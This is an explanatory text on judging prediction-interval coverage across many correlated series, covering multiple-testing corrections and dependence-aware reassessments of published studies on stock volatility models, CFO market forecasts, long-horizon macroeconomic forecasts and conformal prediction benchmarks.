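Researchers often run a coverage test on each series and report the share of rejections, but this share is not a test of the method. If 90 stocks have correct intervals and each test has a size of 5%, 4.5 rejections are expected, whatever the dependence. The standard deviation of the number of rejections is 2.1 if the series are independent, but about 5.1 if their hits have a correlation of 0.32, as in the earlier example with shared volatility. Twelve rejections would therefore be 3.6 standard deviations above expectation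 if the series were independent, but only 1.5 with that correlation.

The share of series that fail the test also depends on the length of the record, because each test has more power with more forecasts. If a method's 90% intervals actually had 85% coverage in every series, it would fail for about a third of the series with 100 forecasts each and for about 90% of them with 500.

Separate tests help identify which series have bad intervals, provided that the evaluator corrects for the number of tests. The Bonferroni method tests each of $n$ series at level $\alpha'/n$ to keep the probability of any false rejection at or below $\alpha'$. With 90 series and $\alpha' = 5\%$, the level for each is 0.056%. The method works under any dependence between the series because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

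Correcting for 90 tests can be very conservative. If all 90 series always hit and missed together, the 90 tests would be identical, and the chance of a false rejection would be 0.06% instead of 5%. The correction also makes real faults hard to find. With 250 forecasts from 90% intervals, a single test rejects at about 35 misses, but the corrected test rejects only at about 42, which is 83% coverage.

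Šidák's correction uses the level $1-(1-\alpha')^{1/n}$, which is 0.057% here. The overall error rate is exactly 5% if the tests are independent, and at most 5% for two-sided tests with jointly normal statistics, whatever their correlations. But the gain over Bonferroni is so small that the choice between them hardly matters.

Like Bonferroni, Holm's method is valid under any dependence, and it is always at least as powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha'/n$, the next with $\alpha'/(n-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

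Using the dependence, as the bootstrap bands for forecast paths do, gives a larger gain. The evaluator resamples whole dates, measures how far each series' coverage is from its average in the original data, and records the largest of the $n$ test statistics in each resample. The 95% quantile of these maxima is the critical value for every series.

False-discovery control limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any false rejection. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha'/n$, and rejects for the $k$ series with the smallest p-values. For example, if ten stocks have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and five above 0.08, the procedure with $\alpha' = 0.05$ rejects for the first four. The fourth p-value is below its threshold of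 0.020, while the fifth is above its threshold of 0.025 and the remaining five are above the largest threshold, 0.05.

| Method, at 5% | Series rejected | What it assumes about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5 | Not applicable |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 | Independence or a certain kind of positive dependence |
| Bonferroni | 2 | Nothing |
| Holm | 2 | Nothing |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1 | Nothing |

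Two-sided coverage tests on correlated stocks may not satisfy the condition under which Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version removes this condition by dividing each threshold by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$, which is 2.9 for ten series and 5.1 for 90. The false discovery rate is an average over possible histories, so even when it is controlled, strong common shocks may produce no false rejections in most histories and dozens in a few.

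### Comparing conditional coverage

An evaluator may want to know which of two methods keeps its coverage closer to nominal as conditions change. But choosing the method with the smaller average squared difference between each miss indicator and $\alpha$ favours the one with more coverage, just as McNemar's test does. If the miss probability is $p$, the expected squared difference is $p(1-2\alpha)+\alpha^2$, which is smallest at $p=0$.

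A conditional coverage loss first estimates the probability $q_t$ of a miss given what was known on the forecast date, then averages $(q_t-\alpha)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate. A forecaster who always issues intervals of ±2.18% misses on 3% of calm days and 38% of turbulent ones. If 80% of days are calm, the loss is $0.8\times0.07^2+0.2\times0.28^2=0.0196$, which corresponds to a typical coverage error of 14 percentage points. A forecaster who adjusts for volatility has a loss of zero, although both cover 90% on average.

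In practice $q_t$ is unknown, and errors in estimating it make every method's loss look larger. With 50 turbulent days, chance alone would add about 0.0018 to the squared error for that group, even for correct intervals. One remedy is to predict the miss probability from earlier dates only, giving $\hat q_t$, and to score each date with

$$(\hat q_t-\alpha)(\text{miss}_t-\alpha).$$

If the interval has the right conditional coverage, the second factor averages zero, so the expected score is zero however poor the prediction is. The expected score is positive if the interval is faulty and the prediction detects the fault. To compare two methods, the evaluator can average the difference between their scores over the series at each date, then apply the same test as for interval scores.

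If the variables used for the prediction do not include volatility, the fixed-width forecaster's score will also be close to zero, and the test will show no difference. The comparison also does not account for interval length.

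## Four panels read with dependence in mind

The tests above need hits or scores for every date, but published studies usually report only averages over all series and dates. A reader can still estimate roughly how much evidence these averages provide. The most detailed example is Barigozzi and Hallin's study of 90 large US stocks, which compares two methods on the same returns.

### Ninety stocks and two methods

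The benchmark method is GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility. It forecasts a stock's variance tomorrow from a constant, today's squared return and today's estimated variance, and it treats each stock separately. The other method is a factor model. It splits each return into a part driven by a few shocks common to all stocks and a part specific to that stock, then splits volatility in the same way. Barigozzi and Hallin use three common shocks for returns and two for volatility. A forecast for one stock can therefore use the recent volatility of the other 89.

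Both methods multiply the volatility forecast by quantiles of the stock's past standardized errors, here from the previous 252 trading days (one year). The factor model uses the logarithms of squared daily shocks, which are very large negative numbers when the shocks are close to zero, so a setting called the capping constant limits how small a shock can be. With a constant of 0.25, the limit applies to about 14% of observations.

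These are the results with a one-year window and a capping constant of 0.25. Lengths are in percentage points of daily return.

| Intervals | Method | Coverage | Above | Below | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Factor model | 90.09% | 4.91% | 5.00% | 6.19 |
| 90% | GARCH | 89.68% | 4.91% | 5.41% | 6.08 |
| 95% | Factor model | 94.52% | 2.71% | 2.77% | 7.77 |
| 95% | GARCH | 94.60% | 2.55% | 2.85% | 7.63 |

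The factor model's 90% intervals have almost perfect coverage, and their misses are split evenly between the two tails. At 95%, GARCH's intervals are shorter and cover slightly more outcomes. Barigozzi and Hallin interpret their averages as slightly favouring the factor model on coverage, with similar lengths, but they call this comparison "somewhat misleading" because of cross-sectional dependence.

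#### How much the averages can show

None of the standard errors below comes from the study. They are rough calculations from its published averages.

GARCH's 90% intervals fall 0.32 points short of nominal coverage. At a hit correlation of 0.16, the value for an error correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.28 points, so the shortfall is 1.1 standard errors. The factor model's coverage is 0.3 standard errors above nominal, so the data do not reject either method at this level. If all the hits were independent, the standard error would be 0.07 points and GARCH's shortfall would be 4.5 standard errors, enough to reject it.

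The hit correlation of 0.16 is an assumption, because the study does not report one, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact value. The shortfall drops below 1.96 standard errors once the hit correlation exceeds 0.05. Normally distributed errors have a hit correlation of 0.05 when the correlation between the errors themselves is about 0.27. Large US stocks very probably had a higher error correlation than that in a period that included the financial crisis.

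The two methods have the same upper violation rate, so the whole difference in coverage comes from GARCH's lower bounds. Its lower violation rate is 0.41 points too high, which is 7.9 naive standard errors. With a correlation of 0.20 between lower violations, the excess is 1.8 standard errors. That is the strongest evidence in the table against GARCH's 90% intervals, but it is not significant at the 5% level.

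Both methods cover too little at the 95% level. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the hits here have a correlation of about 0.14, and coverage falls short by 2.5 standard errors for the factor model and 2.1 for GARCH. Both sets of intervals are probably a little too short, unless shared volatility makes the hits much more correlated than 0.14.

At the 90% level, the factor model's coverage is 0.41 points higher than GARCH's, or about 720 more returns inside its intervals over 1,948 days. Eight days on which all 90 returns fell below GARCH's lower bound but above a slightly lower factor-model bound would account for the whole difference. The published averages cannot show whether the advantage came from eight such days or was small and spread over eight years. A test on the daily differences could show this, but the study does not include one.

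#### Extra length and the choice of settings

The factor model's 90% intervals are also 1.9% longer than GARCH's. If outcomes are normally distributed, lengthening GARCH's intervals by that much would raise their coverage by about 0.65 points, more than the 0.41-point gap between the two methods.

Stock returns are not normal, but the study's GARCH results show roughly how the miss rate changes with interval length. GARCH's miss rate is 20.2% at an average length of 4.52, 10.3% at 6.08 and 5.4% at 7.63, so it falls by almost the same proportion with each added point of length. By interpolation, GARCH intervals with the factor model's average length would cover about 90.2% of outcomes, compared with 90.1% for the factor model. The averages therefore show no advantage for the factor model at equal length.

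The ranking also depends on the settings. The table gives the 90% intervals for several versions of each method.

| Method | Window for past errors | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model, no capping | One year | 89.02% | 6.09 |
| Factor model, constant 0.1 | One year | 89.40% | 6.11 |
| Factor model, constant 0.25 | One year | 90.09% | 6.19 |
| Factor model, constant 0.5 | One year | 91.27% | 6.41 |
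| GARCH | One year | 89.68% | 6.08 |
| GARCH | All past data | 90.36% | 6.02 |

A larger capping constant increases coverage but also lengthens the intervals. With no capping or a constant of 0.1, the factor model covers less than one-year GARCH and has longer intervals. GARCH with all past data covers more than the factor model with a constant of 0.25, and its intervals are 3% shorter.

Barigozzi and Hallin saw these out-of-sample results before recommending a constant of 0.25 for 90% intervals, and they could choose from 16 versions of the factor model but only four of GARCH. Picking GARCH's best window after seeing the results is the same kind of selection, so the last row doesn't prove that GARCH is better.

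#### Tests stock by stock

Barigozzi and Hallin then run a McNemar test for each stock. The table gives the share of the 90 stocks for which the test rejects equal coverage in each direction, with one-year windows.

| Intervals | Level of the test | Factor model covers more | GARCH covers more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 53% | 13% |
| 90% | 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 90% | 1% | 29% | 9% |
| 95% | 10% | 26% | 18% |
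| 95% | 5% | 20% | 12% |
| 95% | 1% | 6% | 11% |

The paper concludes that the factor model outperforms GARCH consistently and significantly, whatever the window and nominal coverage. At 90% coverage, 41 stocks favour the factor model and 11 favour GARCH at the 5% significance level, and the gap is wider with a six-month window (54% against 8%). But at 95% coverage the evidence is much weaker, and in the strictest test twice as many stocks favour GARCH as the factor model.

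These shares have two weaknesses as evidence. A market-wide fall that lands between the two methods' lower bounds counts in favor of the same method in many stocks at once, so the 41 rejections amount to far fewer than 41 separate findings. The McNemar test also favors methods that overcover, and overcoverage is common in this panel.

In separate coverage tests at the 5% level, the factor model's 90% intervals have too little coverage for 12 stocks and too much for 19. A win for the factor model on one of those 19 stocks may mean only that its intervals are too wide. Its 95% intervals have too little coverage for 18 stocks and too much for one.

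(The study's printed formula for the normal approximation to these tests leaves out the division by $M$ under the square root. As printed, a 5% test would reject a 90% interval only if its coverage were below 41%. The correct cut-off is

$$0.90 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times0.9}{1{,}948}} = 88.9\%,$$

and the reported rejections are possible only with a cut-off like this one.)

Two-sided tests reject the 90% claim for 23 of the 90 stocks, when correct intervals would produce 4.5 rejections on average. Dependence between the stocks could produce a total that high, but a common shock pushes the coverage of most stocks in the same direction, so it cannot easily explain why 12 stocks have too little coverage and 19 have too much. More likely, the intervals are too narrow for some stocks and too wide for others, and these errors cancel in the average coverage of 90.09%. AIG, Bank of America and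 Citigroup, all at the centre of the financial crisis, were among the hardest stocks to cover. Exxon Mobil, Cisco and McDonald's were among those with too much coverage.

With a Bonferroni correction to an overall level of 1%, each stock's test has a level of about 0.0001, and no test rejects for any stock. Every stock's 90% intervals therefore had coverage between about 87.5% and 92.5%. The result rules out a gross failure on any one stock but not a moderate one, because a stock with a true coverage of 88% would pass about three times in four. Barigozzi and Hallin call the corrected level overly conservative.

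The tests for runs of misses provide the clearest evidence of a fault. At the 5% level, they reject independence over time for 32 of the 90 stocks with 90% intervals and for 24 with 95% intervals. Same-day dependence barely affects these tests, so common shocks are unlikely to explain 32 rejections when 4.5 are expected.

Barigozzi and Hallin suggest that links within sectors, especially among financial and energy stocks, contain information that their model does not use. A shorter window also helps, since only 20 stocks fail the test at 90% when the quantiles come from the past six months. The study reports these tests only for the factor model, so it doesn't show whether GARCH's misses cluster more or less than the factor model's.

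### Finance chiefs and the stock market

In the stock panel, each series has its own outcome. A survey of American finance chiefs is a more extreme case of dependence, because hundreds of people forecast the same number. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011. In each survey, respondents forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next year and gave one value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and another that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These two values form an equal-tailed 80% interval.

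The surveys produced 13,346 intervals, and the actual return fell inside 36.3% of them. It fell below the interval in 30.5% of cases and above it in 33.2%, and each of these misses should have occurred 10% of the time.

If the 13,346 hits were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 points. Ben-David and colleagues get 7.8 points by computing it from the variation between surveys and allowing for the overlap between one-year forecasts made a quarter apart. That makes the average about as precise as one from 38 independent forecasts, roughly one per survey. Having many respondents in each survey adds very little precision because they all face the same outcome, so their hits can differ only if their intervals do.

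The result holds after the correction, since 36% is still more than five standard errors below 80%. The corrected standard error of 7.8 points may still be too small, because it comes from the Newey–West formula and the 40 surveys cover only about ten separate one-year periods. But even if the true standard error were twice as large, 36% would be 2.8 standard errors below 80%.

The length of the intervals supports the same conclusion and depends far less on those ten years. The average interval was 14.5 points long, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points. A normally distributed return with that spread would fall in a centred interval of 14.5 points about 34% of the time, close to the observed 36%. An informed forecaster could justify intervals shorter than the historical range, but Ben-David and colleagues found that the finance chiefs' forecasts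 had no power to predict the return.

Results for parts of the period need more caution. The table splits the surveys by the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, and also reports results for one calm spell.

| Surveys | Below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006 (calm) | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
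| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

Over the whole decade, the misses are almost evenly split between intervals that were too low and too high, which suggests that the finance chiefs were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. In the calm spell, nearly seven times as many intervals were too low as too high. This is weak evidence of pessimism, because it reflects just three or four separate years of market returns.

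Replications share the problem when they cover the same years. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of Japanese chief executives whose 80% intervals for one-year returns between 2000 and 2011 also had 36.3% coverage. The global financial crisis hit both countries' markets, so the Japanese result is not fully independent support.

#### Have finance chiefs become worse?

Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added 24 surveys to the record, extending it to 2017. The new intervals covered the outcome 24.0% of the time, against 36.8% in the earlier surveys under slightly different data cleaning. Coverage over the full record was 31.5%. They call the 12.8-point drop statistically significant and suggest that finance chiefs have become more miscalibrated.

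If the hits were independent, the drop would be around 20 standard errors. But if the later surveys are as dependent as the earlier ones, the two coverage rates have standard errors of about 8 and 9 points, and their difference has a standard error of about 12. The drop is then only one standard error, which is little evidence that calibration got worse. The evidence that the intervals remained far too short is much stronger, because 24% is about six standard errors below 80%.

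The dependence is clearest in one survey from the first quarter of 2008, in which 280 finance chiefs each gave an interval for the market's return over the following year. The market then fell 47.2%, and none of the intervals contained that return. All 280 misses came from one event, and Boutros and colleagues point out that an unpredictable rise in volatility may make it unfair to call such a miss miscalibration.

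They also followed individual finance chiefs over time. Those whose interval missed the outcome typically lengthened their next one by only about 2 points, from 12.3, and by the ninth miss they did not lengthen it at all.

Duke University now runs the survey with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook Holds Up Despite Continued Tariff Concerns, Uncertainty* (2026) reports average bounds of −2.8% and 12.4% from 328 respondents in the first quarter of 2026. Its *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports −2.2% and 14.2% from 367 respondents in the second quarter. The average lengths are 15.2 and 16.4 percentage points, still well under half the historical range. The current survey limits extreme answers more strictly than the 2013 study did, so small changes in length since then mean little. In 2027 the 695 intervals can be checked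 against only two outcomes, which will share about nine months of returns.

### Macroeconomic averages over 10 to 50 years

Even a long series contains few separate outcomes for judging long-run economic forecasts. Chudý and co-authors avoided this shortage by using daily data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, instead uses about 150 years of annual data from many countries. Its 136 series cover ten variables, such as growth in output per person, inflation and interest rates, with 7 to 18 countries per variable.

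The target is a variable's average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Six simple models, each using only the series' own past, produce 68% intervals. The first forecasts use 48 years of data, typically 1871 to 1918, and the researchers then move forward one year at a time until the record ends in 2020.

For variables without strong persistence, such as output growth, two models did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. One was an AR(1) model, in which each year's value depends on the previous year's. Half of its coverage rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For highly persistent variables, such as interest rates, a random walk, which forecasts no change from the current level, typically covered 58% to 77% of outcomes at 10 years. No model was well calibrated at 50 years.

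Chance alone produces a wide spread in coverage rates, even for correct intervals, because the 25-year averages overlap heavily. So rates between 53% and 78% don't necessarily mean the 68% intervals are poorly calibrated. The next table gives estimates of that spread, assuming annual values are independent and normal. The estimates are not from the study, and the one for 50 years is especially rough.

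| Horizon | Forecasts per series | Separate periods | Equivalent independent forecasts | Middle half of coverage rates, by chance | Middle half observed, AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 93 | 10 | 20 | 61% to 75% | 61% to 80% |
| 25 years | 78 | 4 | 7 | 56% to 80% | 53% to 78% |
| 50 years | 53 | 2 | 3 | 50% to 86% | Not well calibrated |

At 25 years the observed spread is about what correct intervals would produce, and at 10 years it is only slightly wider. Most of the variables are also more persistent than the calculation assumes, which would further widen the spread expected by chance. The data are therefore consistent with Lunsford and West's favourable assessment of the AR(1) model.

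They are also consistent with some badly calibrated models. One series is equivalent to seven independent forecasts, which is too few to tell a true coverage of 60% from 68%, so the evidence has to come from pooling countries. But those countries went through the same depression, world war and 1970s inflation, so their results are not independent either.

If the coverage rates of any two series have a correlation of 0.1, the 92 less persistent series give about as much information as nine independent ones. Their average coverage at 25 years then has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and a true coverage of 60% would be less than one and a half standard errors below nominal.

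The same limit applies to the negative result at 50 years. All the 50-year forecasts are for periods within 1919 to 2020, which has room for only two 50-year periods that don't overlap. A failure across many countries could reflect a flaw in the models or the unusual history of one century, and more countries would do little to separate these explanations. Lunsford and West's practical recommendation at shorter horizons has firmer support because the best-calibrated models also had relatively good interval scores, though their intervals were sometimes longer.

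### Three thousand sales series

Large commercial collections have the opposite shape, with thousands of series and few dates. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, January 2026) benchmarks eight ways of building 90% intervals for the next 12 months on more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and sectors, including fashion, restaurants and electronics. All eight build their intervals around forecasts from automatically chosen ARIMA models.

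The benchmark averages each series' results over the 12 horizons, then over all the series, to get one coverage rate per method. Five of the eight methods reached 90%. One of them, multi-step split conformal prediction, sets the width at each horizon from past errors at that horizon, and it also had the best interval scores. The other two leading methods were adaptive conformal prediction and ARIMA's own intervals, which assume normal errors.

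This averaging order gives every series equal weight, but it also lets errors cancel across horizons and across series. Intervals that are too wide one month ahead and too narrow twelve months ahead can average 90% coverage, and so can a method that covers the restaurant series too often and the fashion series too rarely.

The data may also be too imprecise to support a sharp pass mark at 90%. If each series has one 12-month test period, there are about 36,000 hits, for a naive standard error of 0.16 points. Suppose the test periods cover the same calendar months and hits in different series have a correlation of just 0.02, because of holidays, price rises or a weak economy. The 3,000 series are then equivalent to about 49 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.2 points, even before allowing for dependence between horizons. A method with an average coverage of 89% could easily be as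 well calibrated as one with 91%.

Dependence matters more for the ranking of the leading methods. Sabashvili ranks the methods by interval score within each series, which avoids the problem of different units, and uses a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. At first the top three did not differ significantly. After Sabashvili added more series to increase the test's power, there was a clear order, with the multi-step conformal method first, ARIMA's own intervals second and the adaptive method third.

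The Friedman test assumes the series are independent, so its p-values keep shrinking as the collection grows. At a correlation of 0.02, going from 3,000 to 6,000 series would cut the naive standard error by 29% but barely change the correct one. The final ranking may be right, but the extra series could have made it look significant without adding much information.

One of the eight methods, Global-CP, is also designed to keep all 12 months inside their intervals at once with 90% probability. It pools errors from other series and applies a Bonferroni correction, which for normal errors makes its intervals about 60% longer than ordinary 90% intervals. The benchmark measures Global-CP's coverage over whole 12-month paths but ranks its interval scores against those of methods designed for 90% coverage in each month, so its poor rank mainly reflects the stricter target.
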